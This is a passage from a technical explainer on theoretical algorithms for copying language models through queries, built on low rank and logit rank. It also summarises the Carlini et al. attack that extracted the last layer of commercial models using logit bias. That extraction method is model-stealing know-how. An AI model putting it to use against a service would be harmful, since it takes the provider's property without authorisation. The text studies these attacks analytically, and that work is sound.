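3. **Project.** They look for new weights on the spanning prefixes of length t + 1. Let y be the combination of those prefixes' sketches with these weights. The copier minimises a truncated version of the KL divergence of y from the target, under three conditions:
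   - no weight is larger than 3S in absolute value;
   - every entry of y is at least a small positive floor;
   - the entries of y add up to 1.

The first condition stops the growth seen in the noisy parity example, because every step ends with weights of at most 3S. It also keeps y within the range where the sketches are accurate, since their guarantee covers only combinations with bounded coefficients. The limit is 3S because the true row of a typical prefix needs coefficients of up to 2S, and the proof adjusts these slightly to satisfy the other two conditions.

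Some weights may be negative, so without the floor an entry of y could be negative. The third condition makes y a probability distribution over the sampled continuations, which the projection inequality requires.

In the running example, suppose the copier's target after the text 10 is (0.30, 0.17, 0.18, 0.35), while the true row is (0.286, 0.174, 0.182, 0.358). The rows are short enough here that the copier can use them in full instead of sketches. No combination of the rows for 11 and 00 gives the target exactly. The optimisation returns weights of 0.43 on 11 and 0.57 on 00, instead of the correct 0.40 and 0.60. This reduces the true row's divergence from the copier's estimate from 0.00049 to 0.00038. The improvement is small because most of the error lies along the line between the two spanning rows, and projecting onto that line doesn't remove it.

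Each condition is linear in the weights, and the floor ensures that the quantity to minimise is convex, so the copier can find the minimum in polynomial time. The convexity depends on working with probabilities. Golowich and colleagues work with logits, for which the corresponding problem is not convex, and use a linear program instead.

### Why the divergence has to be truncated

The floor keeps the entries of y positive, but the target can still have negative entries, and a negative number has no logarithm. In the earlier four-token model, row d equals row a minus row b plus row c. If the copier estimates row a as (0.49, 0, 0.51, 0) instead of (0.5, 0, 0.5, 0) and has the other rows right, their estimate for row d is (−0.01, 0.5, 0.51, 0). The L1 error is only 0.02, but the ordinary KL divergence of the true row from this estimate is undefined.

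Liu and Moitra therefore replace each term x · log(x / y) of the divergence with

x · log max(x, c) − x · log max(y, c),

where c is a tiny positive number. If x and y are both above c, nothing changes. If y is zero or negative, c takes its place in the logarithm. In the example, suppose the simulated model gives the first token a probability of 10⁻⁶ and c is 10⁻⁸. The term is then 10⁻⁶ × log 100, or about 0.000005, so the negative estimate has almost no effect.

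The actual value of c is much smaller. Let η₀ be the working accuracy of the spanners and sketches, which must be far below the final target η. Liu and Moitra set c = η₀^(10·O·T·S). (The preprint's listing of the procedure mistakenly has a minus sign in this exponent.) For the running example with T = 4, c would be about 10⁻²⁰⁸ even if η₀ were as large as 0.05. The floor for a continuation is a power of c that depends on how many tokens remain. The simulated model's own probabilities are all above the floor, so truncation never changes the true row.

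Such small numbers are manageable because they appear only inside logarithms, and log(1/c) is 10·O·T·S·log(1/η₀). The accuracy of the sketches also depends on c only through a logarithm. The copier estimates a divergence by averaging over sampled continuations, as with L1 norms, but each term now includes a logarithm. This raises the largest possible term by roughly a factor of log(1/c) times the length of the text, so polynomially many samples are still enough.

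Truncation slightly weakens the projection inequality. After the copier raises the small entries of the target to the floor, the entries may add up to some total C other than 1. The proof divides them by C, applies the ordinary inequality and obtains

KL(z‖x*) ≤ KL(z‖target) + log C.

For a single token, log C may not be small, because the copier divided by their own estimate of that token's probability. But these terms and the errors in the next-token probabilities together add very little when averaged over all possible tokens, because the unconditioned row sums to nearly 1.

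### From one step to a whole text

For now, we ignore the truncation and the rare prefixes, and assume that inaccuracies in the sketches and spanners add at most ε to the divergence at each step. The copier begins with the exact row of the empty prefix, so the divergence starts at zero. When a token appears, the average divergence falls by the amount that came from that token, by the chain rule. The projection then adds at most ε.

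Since the divergence can't become negative, the amounts that come from individual tokens add up to at most Tε over the whole text. By the chain rule, this sum is the KL divergence of the original from the copy over complete sequences. Pinsker's inequality converts it into a total variation distance:

TV(P, Q) ≤ √(KL(P‖Q) / 2).

With T = 100 and ε = 10⁻⁶, the divergence is at most 0.0001 and the total variation distance is at most 0.0071. If the error doubled at each token instead, the bound would exceed 1 after about 20 tokens.

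The full proof by Liu and Moitra is less direct because it must handle the prefixes that the spanner misses. They call a prefix good if it and all its shorter prefixes have rows close to a suitable combination of spanning rows. At each length, at most a share η₀ of prefixes have rows that fail this closeness condition, so at most a share Tη₀ of texts contain a prefix that isn't good.

The projection inequality doesn't apply to a bad prefix, since its true row may be far from K. Its divergence could be infinite without truncation, but with truncation it is at most 2T · log(1/c). All the bad prefixes together therefore add at most

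5T · log(1/c) · Tη₀ = 50 · O · S · T³ · η₀ · log(1/η₀)

to the average divergence. This is less than √η₀ if η₀ is small enough. After adding the other inaccuracies, Liu and Moitra find that the average divergence over good prefixes rises by at most 3√η₀ per token. After t tokens it is at most 3t√η₀, and after a small correction for rescaling, at most η₀^0.4.

A small average still allows large errors after a few prefixes. If the L1 distance between the true row and the copy's row is at least η₀^0.1, Pinsker's inequality implies a divergence of at least η₀^0.2 / 2. Markov's inequality, which limits how often a non-negative quantity can far exceed its average, shows that this happens for at most a fraction 2η₀^0.2 of the good prefixes. For the other good prefixes, the copy's next-token probabilities are within 2η₀^0.1 of the simulated model's in total variation distance.

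These averages are over texts from the simulated model, but the copier generates text from the copy. Liu and Moitra connect the two with a hybrid model, which generates text like the copy until it reaches a prefix where the copy's row is badly wrong, and like the simulated model from then on.

- The hybrid's next-token probabilities are always close to the simulated model's. The small errors at each token add up, as in the previous section, so the two models are at most 2Tη₀^0.1 apart.
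- The hybrid differs from the copy only in texts that reach a badly wrong prefix. These are rare under the simulated model, and therefore also under the hybrid, which is close to it.

Combining the two gives a distance of at most 10Tη₀^0.1 between the copy and the simulated model. Liu and Moitra make this bound equal to a chosen target η by setting η₀ = (0.1η/T)^10. The simulated model is very close to the original, which completes the proof of their theorem.

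### Computation at inference time

Liu and Moitra present their result as an example of how a model can improve greatly when it is allowed to solve harder problems at inference time, the stage at which a finished model produces output. The abstracts of the preprint and the published version both qualify this claim with the words "at least theoretically". Liu and Moitra call the general idea the "driving philosophy" behind o1, a model that OpenAI released in 2024 and trained to write out long reasoning before it answers. They note that little theory explains when extra computation provably helps.

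Starting from the spanning prefixes, a copier can generate text by multiplying by fixed matrices, which takes little computation but may let the errors grow exponentially. With the same prefixes, they can instead solve an optimisation problem after each token. This takes more computation, but the errors provably only add up.

However, the theorem doesn't show that the extra computation is necessary. The exponential bound for fixed matrices is only an upper limit on their error, and the noisy parity example shows only that the error can grow exponentially when the coefficients are badly chosen. Better coefficients, or another fast way of generating text from the same description, might also work. Ruling this out would require a proof that every fast method fails on some low-rank model, which Liu and Moitra don't attempt.

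The comparison with reasoning models is also loose. A reasoning model uses its extra computation to write more text and try to reach a better answer, whereas the copier writes no extra text and tries to match the original's probabilities, including those of the original's mistakes. The projection works only because the copier can describe a convex set that almost certainly contains a close approximation to the true row. A model checking its own argument has no comparable set of candidate answers, so the proof is no reason to expect that longer reasoning will correct its errors.

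## What the guarantee costs and what it assumes

Liu and Moitra's theorem bounds the resources needed to copy a model by a polynomial in S, O, T and 1/η, but it doesn't give the exponents. Their lemmas contain enough numbers to estimate the exponents, which are enormous.

### Where the costs come from

The copier makes queries only when they reach a new node of the tree. Estimating the next-token probabilities there to within ε takes on the order of (O + T log O)/ε² queries, ignoring a small term for the allowed chance of failure. The copier may also visit many nodes. With n candidate prefixes of some length and k continuations drawn after each, they look up the probability of all nk continuations after every candidate. That makes n²k lookups, each passing through up to T nodes.

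Learning time includes every lookup, even when the nodes are old and require no queries. It also includes the singular value decomposition of a table with n rows and nk columns.

The final sketches take up almost all of the storage. The copier keeps up to S(O + 1) of them for each length, and their size depends on the target accuracy. The idealised copier needed only S²OT coefficients, whatever the accuracy.

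Three results in the proof determine how large these numbers get:

- To find a spanner that misses at most a share ρ of prefixes, the copier samples (S/ρ)^10 prefixes, times a logarithmic factor.
- To sketch n rows with accuracy γ, they draw at least 100 · n² · r⁴ · L⁴ / γ² continuations in total, where r limits the size and number of the coefficients and L is a logarithm.
- To get a finished copy within η of the original, they run everything at the working accuracy η₀ = (0.1η/T)^10.

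The last of these matters most because it affects the others. A sketch whose size grows as 1/η₀² therefore grows as (10T/η)^20. Doubling the text length T or halving the target error η multiplies that size by 2^20, or about a million.

### A worked case with ten tokens

In the two-state running example with T = 10 and a target error of 0.1, the working accuracy is (0.1 × 0.1 / 10)¹⁰ = 10⁻³⁰, so the factor 1/η₀² alone is 10⁶⁰. The other factors in the sketching lemma multiply this by about 10³⁰, mostly because L contains the logarithm of the tiny truncation threshold.

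The proof also requires a spanner error γ with γ^0.1 ≤ η₀, and an even smaller error for the simulated model. These conditions imply larger numbers than the one above, and the table gives the minimum for each.

| Quantity | Condition in the proof | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Working accuracy η₀ | (0.1η/T)^10 | 10⁻³⁰ |
| Entries in each final sketch | at least 1/η₀² | more than 10^60 |
| Spanner error γ | γ^0.1 ≤ η₀ | at most 10⁻³⁰⁰ |
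| Sampled prefixes of each length | (S/γ)^10 | more than 10^3000 |
| Next-token error ε | ε^0.1 < γ | below 10⁻³⁰⁰⁰ |
| Queries at each node | about 1/ε² | more than 10^6000 |

But a binary model of this length has only 1,024 possible sequences. A copier could ignore the low rank, sample 30,000 sequences from it and count how often each one appears. The average error would be at most ½ · √(1,024 / 30,000) = 0.092, and the copy would be within 0.1 of the original more than 95% of the time.

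The number of samples that counting needs grows exponentially with the length of the text, so it eventually exceeds the polynomial. The factor (100T)^20 alone equals the roughly 25 · 2^T samples needed for counting at about 290 tokens, where both are around 10^89.

The theorem therefore shows that the resources needed to copy a model grow polynomially. It does not describe a usable attack, nor does it show that copying has to take this many resources. Liu and Moitra wanted a polynomial bound and did not optimise the constants. They leave most of the polynomials unspecified and use generous round exponents elsewhere.

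Two comparisons suggest how loose the bounds are. At rank 2, the paper's lemma requires 200^10, or about 10^23, sampled prefixes to find a spanner that misses at most 1% of prefixes, while the counting argument given earlier requires 2,000. If we ignore truncation and rare prefixes, as in the simplified analysis of text generation, an added divergence of 0.002 per token is small enough to keep the total variation distance within 0.1 after ten tokens. The full proof uses 10⁻³⁰ because it handles rare prefixes and truncation with several crude inequalities, each of which weakens the bound by a power of η₀.

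### How many queries any method needs

Some of the querying is unavoidable. For example, a model with T = 2 might have S equally likely first tokens, each followed by its own distribution over O tokens. Such a model has rank at most S. If the S distributions are unrelated, a query about one gives no information about the others.

Learning a single distribution over O tokens takes on the order of O/η² samples. Suppose the tokens are split into pairs, and the two tokens in each pair have probabilities (1 + a)/O and (1 − a)/O, assigned at random. A copier who can't tell which token in each pair is more likely makes an error of about a/2 in total variation distance. If a is several times η, the copier must identify the likelier token in most pairs to keep the error near η. This takes around 1/a² samples from each pair, as it would to tell which side a slightly biased coin favors. There are O/2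 pairs, so the total is on the order of O/η².

*Limitations on Autoregressive Token Generation via Sequential Sampling* (2026) uses a similar pairing in which one token of each pair has all the pair's probability. Although a single sample from a pair shows which token that is, the number of samples needed for an expected KL divergence of at most ¼ still grows in proportion to the number of outcomes.

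With S unrelated distributions and a vocabulary of O tokens, the copier needs on the order of SO/η² queries. For S = O = 2 and η = 0.1, this is 400. For a rank of 100, the Qwen vocabulary of 151,643 tokens and the same η, it is about 1.5 billion.

A different example shows that the number of queries must grow at least as fast as S². Suppose a model writes k random bits and then a label, which it looks up in a table with a random entry for each of the 2^k strings. It reports the entry correctly with probability 0.9. The rank is at most 2^(k/2), because for every t the prefix-continuation matrix has either at most that many rows or at most that many independent columns. Each query gives the copier a noisy reading of one table entry. The copier's label probabilities are off by 0.4 on average for any entry they haven't seen, so to reach an error of 0.1 they must query about three quarters of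 the table. This takes about 0.75 · S² queries, where S = 2^(k/2). With k = 40, the rank is about a million and the copier needs more than 800 billion queries.

These lower bounds are far below the algorithm's upper bound, and the closest later results don't narrow the gap. *Sequences of Logits Reveal the Low Rank Structure of Language Models* (2025) and the 2025 paper by Golowich and colleagues prove learning theorems for a different class of models, with stronger queries, and both again describe their upper bounds only as polynomial.

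### The time needed to generate a text

The theorem states that the copier can generate a text in time polynomial in S, O, T and log(1/η). The dependence on log(1/η) would make a much more accurate copy barely slower to use, but the procedure in the preprint does not seem to achieve it.

After each token, the copier solves an optimisation problem with one objective term and one floor condition for every entry of a sketch. Liu and Moitra's assumptions for the generation procedure give the sketches a number of entries polynomial in 1/η, so the copier can't even read a sketch in time polynomial in log(1/η). In the ten-token example, the copier would have to go through more than 10^60 entries after every token.

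The preprint gives the faster time in one sentence at the end of its proof, without deriving it. A logarithmic dependence is right for the number of digits in the calculation and the precision of the optimisation, but not for the length of the sketches. Liu and Moitra's STOC version is seven pages long, and its abstract doesn't mention generation time.

The argument as written therefore supports a generation time polynomial in S, O, T and 1/η. This is still efficient by theorists' standards, and the rest of the theorem doesn't depend on the generation time. A faster procedure may exist, such as one that first compresses the sketches, but the proof would need another step to show this.

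### What the proof assumes about the queries

In the definition by Kakade and colleagues, each answer is independent of all other randomness. The copier relies on this independence when repeating a query to estimate a probability. In the running example, the prefix 11 leads to another 1 with probability 0.701. A service that always returned the most likely token would return 1 every time, and one that stored its first answer would keep repeating it. In both cases the copier would conclude that the next token is certain.

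A copier can sometimes do without fresh samples. Suppose a noisy parity model always gives the same label for the same string, even when the label is wrong. The copier can still find out whether the parity includes bit i by flipping that bit in many random strings and taking a majority vote on whether the label changes. The vote works because each comparison is right 82% of the time when 10% of labels are wrong. But this method requires knowing that the model computes a parity, and the general algorithm still needs fresh samples.

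The copier must also be able to query any prefix, however improbable. They need this to query rare one-token extensions of spanning prefixes and to fill in the sketches. To fill in a sketch, they take a continuation drawn after one prefix and look up its probability after another, so their queries join the start of one text to part of a different one. With a real language model, many of these prompts would be nonsense. If the service refused them or answered them differently, the sketches would be wrong. If it accepted no prefixes and only produced complete texts, the copier could learn only from random samples.

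The model has to return consistent outputs even after prefixes that it could never produce. Ordinary neural language models do this automatically, since they compute next-token probabilities for any input.

### What it assumes about the model

The fixed length T is mostly a convenience, and *Sequences of Logits Reveal the Low Rank Structure of Language Models* makes the same simplification. Texts that end earlier can be padded to length T by repeating an end token. All finished texts then have the same row, so padding raises the rank by at most 1. But T has to be at least the maximum text length, and the work required grows with a high power of T. The copy also can't continue past T tokens, because the copier learns separate spanning prefixes for each length, and only for lengths up to T.

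The copier has to know an upper limit on the rank S. If they set it too high, they waste queries, and if they set it too low, the guarantee no longer applies. This is a mild requirement, because they can try S = 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on and test each copy. They know the probability P(x) of any text x under the simulated model. They can also compute its probability Q(x) under the copy, by multiplying the next-token probabilities from the generation procedure. The total variation distance between the two models is the average of

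max(0, 1 − Q(x)/P(x))

over texts x drawn from the simulated model. Each value is between 0 and 1, so by Hoeffding's inequality about 740 texts are enough to estimate the distance to within 0.05 with 95% confidence. The copier stops at the first copy that passes.

Testing is also possible with other kinds of access. *Distance Estimation for High-Dimensional Discrete Distributions* (Meel, Kumar and Pote, 2025) gives a method for estimating the distance between two distributions over n-part sequences to within ε, using about n³/ε⁵ queries. The method's queries can fix the values at any chosen positions, but a copier can fix only a prefix.

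The most restrictive assumption is low rank itself. The original only has to be close to rank S, because the proof already has to deal with a simulated model that is only close to low-rank. Close means that some distribution of rank S has the same next-token probabilities as the original after *every* prefix, to within one over a large polynomial in S, O, T and 1/η. In the ten-token example, this tolerance is below 10⁻³⁰⁰⁰, which is too small to matter in practice.

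The rank assumption must also hold for every prefix, including rare ones that barely affect a copy's accuracy. Suppose a model usually flips a fair coin for each token, but with probability 0.01 it opens with a special marker, writes 50 random bits and then repeats them. A copy that always flips coins is within 0.01 of this model in total variation distance, so it would meet a target of 0.05. But about 1% of the prefixes sampled by Liu and Moitra's algorithm begin with the marker, and after the 50 random bits nearly every one of these has a row unlike all the others. The algorithm would therefore find far more directions than the assumed rank allows, and the proof would no longer apply. Golowich and colleagues later required closeness to low rank only on average, although for log-probabilities instead of probabilities.

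The guarantee also assumes that the distribution of text the service produces has low rank. Many services let users change the temperature, which controls how dominant likely tokens are. Changing it affects the next-token probabilities non-linearly, so a model with low rank at one temperature may have a much higher rank at another.

### Rank as a measure of how hard a model is to steal

Liu and Moitra suggest that rank can be a useful proxy for how hard a model is to steal. They compare it to Bellman rank in reinforcement learning, which helps explain how much data an agent needs to learn a nearly optimal policy.

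Their theorem supports one half of this idea by showing that the number of queries can't grow exponentially if the rank is low and O, T and 1/η are moderate. The model with a random table gives some support to the other half, because it has a high rank and takes many queries to copy.

A model can have high rank and still be easy to copy. A model that writes k/2 random bits and then repeats them has rank 2^(k/2), which is also the upper limit on the rank of the table model with k bits. Copying the table model requires about 2^k queries, while someone who suspects that the first model repeats its bits can confirm it with a handful.

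*Sequences of Logits Reveal the Low Rank Structure of Language Models* studies models whose hidden state is a list of d numbers and whose next-token log-probabilities are, up to a constant, linear functions of that state. The paper proves that a copier who can see these log-probabilities can learn any such model with a number of queries polynomial in d. A model of this kind can repeat k/2 bits almost perfectly with d = k/2 + 1, by storing each bit in its own position along with one constant. For the repeating model, d is therefore a much better guide to the difficulty of learning it than the rank is.

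Rank also depends on details that don't matter to a thief. An owner could add a tiny random-looking change to the probabilities after every prefix, which would raise the rank enormously. If the changes add up to a total variation distance of at most 0.001, any copy within 0.05 of the old model is within 0.051 of the new one. For example, the copier learns the simulated model despite its high rank. A better measure would be the smallest rank of any distribution close enough to the original for the accuracy the thief wants.

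No measure of the model alone can determine how hard it is to steal, because the difficulty also depends on the type of access, as it does for noisy parity.

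## Whether real language models have low rank

Real language models don't have low rank in the sense that Liu and Moitra's theorem requires, because they can repeat text on request. Their log-probabilities show some low-rank structure, but the measured errors of low-rank approximations shrink very slowly as the rank increases.

### The copying counterexample

Moitra said in *Vignettes in Learning Theory I*, a lecture at Columbia University, that modern language models are not low-rank because their prefix-continuation matrices contain a huge identity matrix.

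Suppose a user asks a chatbot to repeat a string of 20 bits. There are 2^20 = 1,048,576 possible requests, each with its own nearly certain continuation. If the model never makes a mistake, the block of the matrix with these requests as rows and the repeated strings as columns has 1s on the diagonal and 0s elsewhere. Its rank is therefore 1,048,576, as for the earlier model that repeats its own random bits, and the rank of the whole matrix is at least as high.

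Occasional mistakes don't lower the rank. If the model repeats each string correctly with probability above one half, every diagonal entry is larger than the sum of the other entries in its row, and a matrix with this property has full rank.

A low-rank model can't come close to this behaviour. In a model of rank r, the same block has at most r non-zero eigenvalues. None exceeds 1 in absolute value, because the entries of each row are probabilities that add up to at most 1. The diagonal entries add up to the sum of the eigenvalues, so their total is at most r. The model therefore repeats a string correctly with an average probability of at most r/1,048,576, which is less than 0.1% at rank 1,000.

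The required rank grows much faster with a realistic vocabulary. A model needs a rank of about 5 × 10^20 to repeat any sequence of four tokens from the Qwen vocabulary. Users may rarely ask for this, but the theorem assumes low rank, or something extremely close to it, after every prefix.

### Three tables that can have low rank

Researchers also use "low rank" for tables of logits, the scores from which a language model computes its next-token probabilities. The model exponentiates the logits and rescales the results to add up to 1, an operation called softmax. Three different tables matter here:

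| Table | Columns | Entry in the row for prefix h |
|---|---|---|
| Continuation probabilities | Every continuation f | Probability of f after h |
| Next-token logits | Every token z | Logit of z after h |
| Logits across continuations | Every pair of a continuation f and a token z | Logit of z after h followed by f |

Liu and Moitra's theorem is about continuation probabilities, but in nearly all modern language models it is the next-token logits that have low rank by design. The model's last step multiplies a hidden vector of d numbers by a fixed matrix with one row for each token in the vocabulary, so the logit vectors from any set of prompts span at most d dimensions. The width d is usually far smaller than the vocabulary size. In the LLaMA models, for example, d is between 4,096 and 8,192 and the vocabulary has 32,000 tokens.

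In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024), Carlini, Paleka and colleagues used this fact to attack commercial systems. They sent a model more than d random prompts, collected the logits into a matrix and computed its singular values, which drop sharply after about the dth. On Pythia 1.4B, an open model of width 2,048, the largest drop came after the 2,047th value. The same calculation yields the last layer's matrix, up to an unknown linear transformation.

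The commercial services returned log-probabilities for only the five most likely tokens, but they let users add a bias to the logits of chosen tokens. Carlini and colleagues used the bias to push four tokens at a time into the top five, next to a fixed reference token, and calculated how their logits differed from the reference token's. For less than $20, they extracted the whole last layer of OpenAI's ada and babbage models. They also found the width of gpt-3.5-turbo and estimated that extracting its last layer would cost under $2,000. OpenAI and Google then changed their services to make the attack harder.

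The attack doesn't reveal how the hidden vector depends on the prompt, so it leaves most of the model unknown. For the same reason, low rank in next-token logits doesn't imply low rank in logits across continuations. For example, a model of width 1 has a single number as its hidden vector, and that number could be random for each text of 20 bits. The table of next-token logits after these texts would have rank 1. But if the first ten bits of each text determine the row and the last ten determine the column, the same numbers form a random table with 1,024 rows and 1,024 columns, which almost certainly has rank 1,024.

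### Logit rank

The formal definition uses centred logits. For a prefix h and a token z,

L(z | h) = log Pr[z | h] − (1/O) · Σ_z′ log Pr[z′ | h].

The second term is the average log-probability over all O tokens. Subtracting it removes a constant that doesn't affect the probabilities. In the two-state running example, the next token after the prefix 11 is 1 with probability 0.701, so the centred logits are 0.43 for a 1 and −0.43 for a 0.

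The logit matrix for a set H of prefixes and a set F of continuations has a row for each prefix h in H and a column for each pair (f, z) of a continuation f in F and a token z. The continuations may be shorter than the rest of the text. The entry in row h and column (f, z) is L(z | hf). A model has logit rank d if this matrix has rank at most d for every choice of H and F. If F contains every possible continuation, the row for a prefix is enough to generate text from that prefix, because it gives the next-token logits at every later point.

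Changing the temperature divides all the centred logits by the same number, so it doesn't change the logit rank, but it can change the rank of the continuation probabilities.

Low logit rank doesn't imply low rank in the probabilities. Consider a model that repeats a string of 20 bits and gets each bit right with probability 0.99, independently of the others. Write the bits as +1 and −1. After the string h and the first j bits of the copy, the centred logit of the next bit z is

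2.30 · h_(j+1) · z,

where 2.30 is half the logarithm of 0.99/0.01. Each column of the logit matrix thus depends on a single bit of h, and the rank is 20.

The probability of a whole 20-bit copy is a product of 20 factors, each 0.99 for a correct bit or 0.01 for a wrong one. For one bit, the probabilities form a 2 × 2 matrix with 0.99 on the diagonal and 0.01 off it, which has rank 2. Each further bit doubles the rank, so for 20 bits the rank is 1,048,576. The rank grows exponentially because probabilities multiply across positions, whereas logits add.

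A model's logit matrix can also have higher rank than its probability matrix. With T = 4, the running example's matrix of continuation probabilities after two tokens has rank 2, but its logit matrix at the same point has rank 3. *Deep Sequence Modeling with Quantum Dynamics* (2026) points out that taking logarithms of the entries can change the rank of even a 2 × 2 matrix. Evidence that a model has low logit rank therefore can't show that Liu and Moitra's theorem applies to it.

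### Measurements on five models

In *Sequences of Logits Reveal the Low Rank Structure of Language Models*, Noah Golowich, Allen Liu (who also worked on the theorem) and Abhishek Shetty measured how close real models come to having low logit rank. They tested four transformers (OLMo-1b, OLMo-7b, Llama-1b and Gemma-1b) and Mamba-1.4b, which has a different architecture.

The main experiments used about 10,000 prefixes and 10,000 continuations from Wikipedia. Each prefix was the beginning of a random 200-character passage, cut off after at least 50 characters, and each continuation was the end of such a passage. The prefixes and continuations came from different articles, so most of the combined texts change subject in the middle.

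With a vocabulary of about 100,000 tokens, the full matrix would have 10^13 entries, so the researchers kept only 50 tokens for each continuation, the ones to which the model assigned the highest probability after that continuation alone. Keeping 50 random tokens instead, or the 200 most likely, gave similar results.

The singular values fell roughly as a power law, with the ith proportional to i^(−α):

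| Model | α |
|---|---|
| Llama-1b | 0.573 |
| Gemma-1b | 0.565 |
| Mamba-1.4b | 0.563 |
| OLMo-1b | 0.561 |
| OLMo-7b | 0.536 |
| OLMo-1b before training | 0.374 |

On scientific papers, code, mathematics and general web text, α for OLMo-1b was between 0.539 and 0.598.

A fixed rank is enough to approximate the matrix as it grows only if α is above ½. The squared error of the best rank-r approximation is the sum of the squares of the singular values after the rth, which is proportional to the sum of i^(−2α) over all i > r. If α is above ½, this sum stays bounded however large the matrix becomes, so a fixed rank can achieve any given relative error, whereas if α is below ½, the rank has to grow in proportion to the size of the matrix. α is above ½ for all the trained models and below ½ for the untrained one, which suggests that models acquire their approximate low-rank structure in training.

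The trained models have α only slightly above ½. The relative error falls as r^(−(α − ½)), so halving it takes 2^(1/(α − ½)) times the rank. If the power law continued indefinitely, this factor would be about 13,000 for Llama-1b and 230 million for OLMo-7b, so the required rank can be impractically large even when it doesn't depend on the size of the matrix.

The researchers also report that the fitted α tends to decrease slightly as they add prefixes and continuations. They suggest this may be because a small irregularity in the first few singular values then affects the fit less. OLMo-7b's α is only 0.036 above the threshold, so a modest further decrease would reverse the conclusion for very large matrices.

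They also calculated the average KL divergence between the model's next-token distributions and those of the low-rank approximation, counting only the 50 selected tokens. This divergence also fell roughly as a power law in the rank, and matrices with up to 16 times fewer entries gave similar curves. During the training of OLMo-1b, the divergence at a given rank dropped considerably early on and then rose slowly.

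### Generating text from unrelated prompts

If the logit matrix is close to low rank, the row for one prompt should be close to a combination of the rows for others. The three researchers used this to generate text from a target prompt with OLMo-1b, by combining its logits after other prompts:

1. They collected 40,000 other prompts of 8 to 30 tokens and 10,000 continuations of up to about 22 tokens.
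2. They used linear regression to find a weight for each of the other prompts, so that the weighted sum of their rows was as close as possible to the target's row.
3. To generate a token, they appended the text generated so far to each of the 40,000 prompts, added up the resulting logits with these weights, applied softmax and drew the token.

They did this for 50 target prompts and generated five texts of 15 tokens from each. In a harder version, they shuffled all the tokens among the other prompts, and likewise among the continuations, which turned both into nonsense. The table gives the KL divergence between each method's next-token distributions and the model's own, summed over the 15 tokens:

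| Method | Ordinary prompts | Nonsense prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Weights fitted on 10,000 continuations | 2.85 | 4.95 |
| An earlier training checkpoint of OLMo-1b | 6.46 | 6.55 |
| Weights fitted on the next token only | 10.79 | 14.41 |
| OLMo-1b limited to the last five tokens | 17.77 | 17.56 |

The weights fitted only on the next token rely on the low rank that the last layer guarantees. They work well for the first generated token but much worse after that, so the better result in the first row depends on structure that extends across continuations.

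Even with nonsense prompts, the generated text often used information from the target. For a target that described a radio station in Stuart, Oklahoma, one continuation was that the station "is locally owned by Quad Cities Radio". Other continuations were garbled.

Nonsense text works because the linear relations between prompts are largely the same whatever text follows them. The researchers computed the main directions of variation among the prompts, once with ordinary continuations and once with shuffled ones. The two sets of directions overlapped much more than random subspaces do. Different trained models also shared many of these directions.

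However, copying a model this way takes a very large number of queries. Each token takes 40,000, so a 15-token text takes 600,000. To fit the weights, the researchers also had to query the target prompt itself, followed by each of the 10,000 continuations. They expect that another model could supply the weights but didn't test this. The experiment shows that rows are approximately related to one another, but because it combined 40,000 prompts, it doesn't show that a small number would be enough.

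### How slowly the error falls

In a second paper, from December 2025, Golowich and colleagues measured OLMo2-1b against the definition of approximate logit rank from their learning theorem. This definition limits the average absolute error of the logits over independently drawn prefixes and continuations, distributed essentially as the model would generate them.

They had the model generate 4,000 prefixes and 4,000 continuations, each 1 to 20 tokens long, and approximated the logit matrix at ranks from 5 to 500. The average error was roughly proportional to the rank to the power −0.1. It was nearly the same for matrices with half or a quarter as many entries.

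With an exponent of −0.1, the error falls very slowly as the rank grows. Halving the error requires multiplying the rank by 2^10 = 1,024. Over the whole measured range, the rank increases by a factor of 100 and the error falls by only 37%. If the same law continued, halving the error at rank 500 would require a rank of 512,000, and reducing it to a tenth would require a rank of 5 trillion.

The experiment can't test these extrapolations. A matrix with 4,000 rows has rank at most 4,000, so a rank-4,000 approximation has zero error for any model. Golowich and colleagues acknowledge that their theorem needs the error to fall as a large negative power of the rank, which is much faster than they measured.

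### What a sample can show about an exponentially large table

The rank of a sampled matrix is only a lower limit on the rank of the full matrix, which can be far higher. In the copying example, suppose 4,000 of the 1,048,576 requests are drawn at random and, independently, 4,000 of the possible copies. The resulting table has 16 million entries, of which only about 15 are expected to pair a request with its own string. If the model copies perfectly, all the others are zero, so the sample has a rank of about 15, although the full block has a rank of more than a million.

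A logit matrix can also have a high rank that doesn't show up in samples of ordinary text. Suppose a model reads two strings of 20 bits and reports whether the number of positions where both have a 1 is even or odd. With the first string as the prefix and the second as the continuation, the logits of the answer form a table of positive and negative numbers of equal size. The table has 1,048,576 rows, all perpendicular to one another, so its rank is 1,048,576 and no low-rank table approximates it well. Random passages from Wikipedia would almost never contain such a problem, and the few that did would barely affect an average over all the passages.

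The samples do support a claim about typical text. When the average error at a given rank stays the same as the sample grows, the approximation probably isn't just fitting the particular prefixes and continuations in the sample. This is reasonable evidence for ranks up to a few hundred, short passages like those sampled, and models of up to 7 billion parameters, but there is little evidence for prompts of thousands of tokens or for much larger models.

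No independent group appears to have published a replication of the rank measurements as of early December 2026. Mehrotra, Saberi and Velegkas (2026) present the results favourably in *ReFoRM Reading Group*, slides for a Stanford seminar, but note that transformers don't have low logit rank in the worst case and that the full matrix is too large to compute. They say it is an open question why the structure appears during training.

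One possible explanation for low rank in language models is that language itself has this structure. *Tracing LLM Behavior to the Training Data with Empirical Next-Token Distributions* (2026) provides some evidence for single tokens. It fits logits of rank 2,560 to next-token frequencies counted in real text, without using a model's predictions, and finds a good approximation. But it doesn't show whether this would hold for a larger sample, and it doesn't examine logits across continuations.

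Other work in 2026 gives indirect support. *Subliminal Effects in Your Data* uses the linear structure of logits to explain how training data can transmit traits that no single example reveals. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* tests a related way of selecting data, which scores pairs of answers by how much an instruction such as "You are extremely sycophantic" shifts the model's log-probabilities towards the preferred answer. Training on the selected pairs strengthened the intended trait more than training on random pairs did. This suggests that linear relations between log-probabilities help predict how models behave, but neither result shows how high the logit rank is.

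## A later algorithm for models with low logit rank

Real language models are closer to having low logit rank than to having low-rank probabilities, so a learning theorem about logit rank is more relevant to them. Golowich and colleagues proved one in December 2025. Their algorithm follows the outline of Liu and Moitra's but requires a stronger kind of query and replaces two of the main steps.

### The guarantee

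The algorithm assumes that a copier can choose any prefix and receive the logits of all O possible next tokens. If the model is close enough to logit rank d, the algorithm produces, with high probability, a copy within total variation distance η of the original. The number of queries and the running time are polynomial in d, O, T and 1/η.

The detailed version of the theorem also gives exponents. Apart from logarithmic factors, the number of queries is of order

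d⁴ · T¹³ · O / η⁴.

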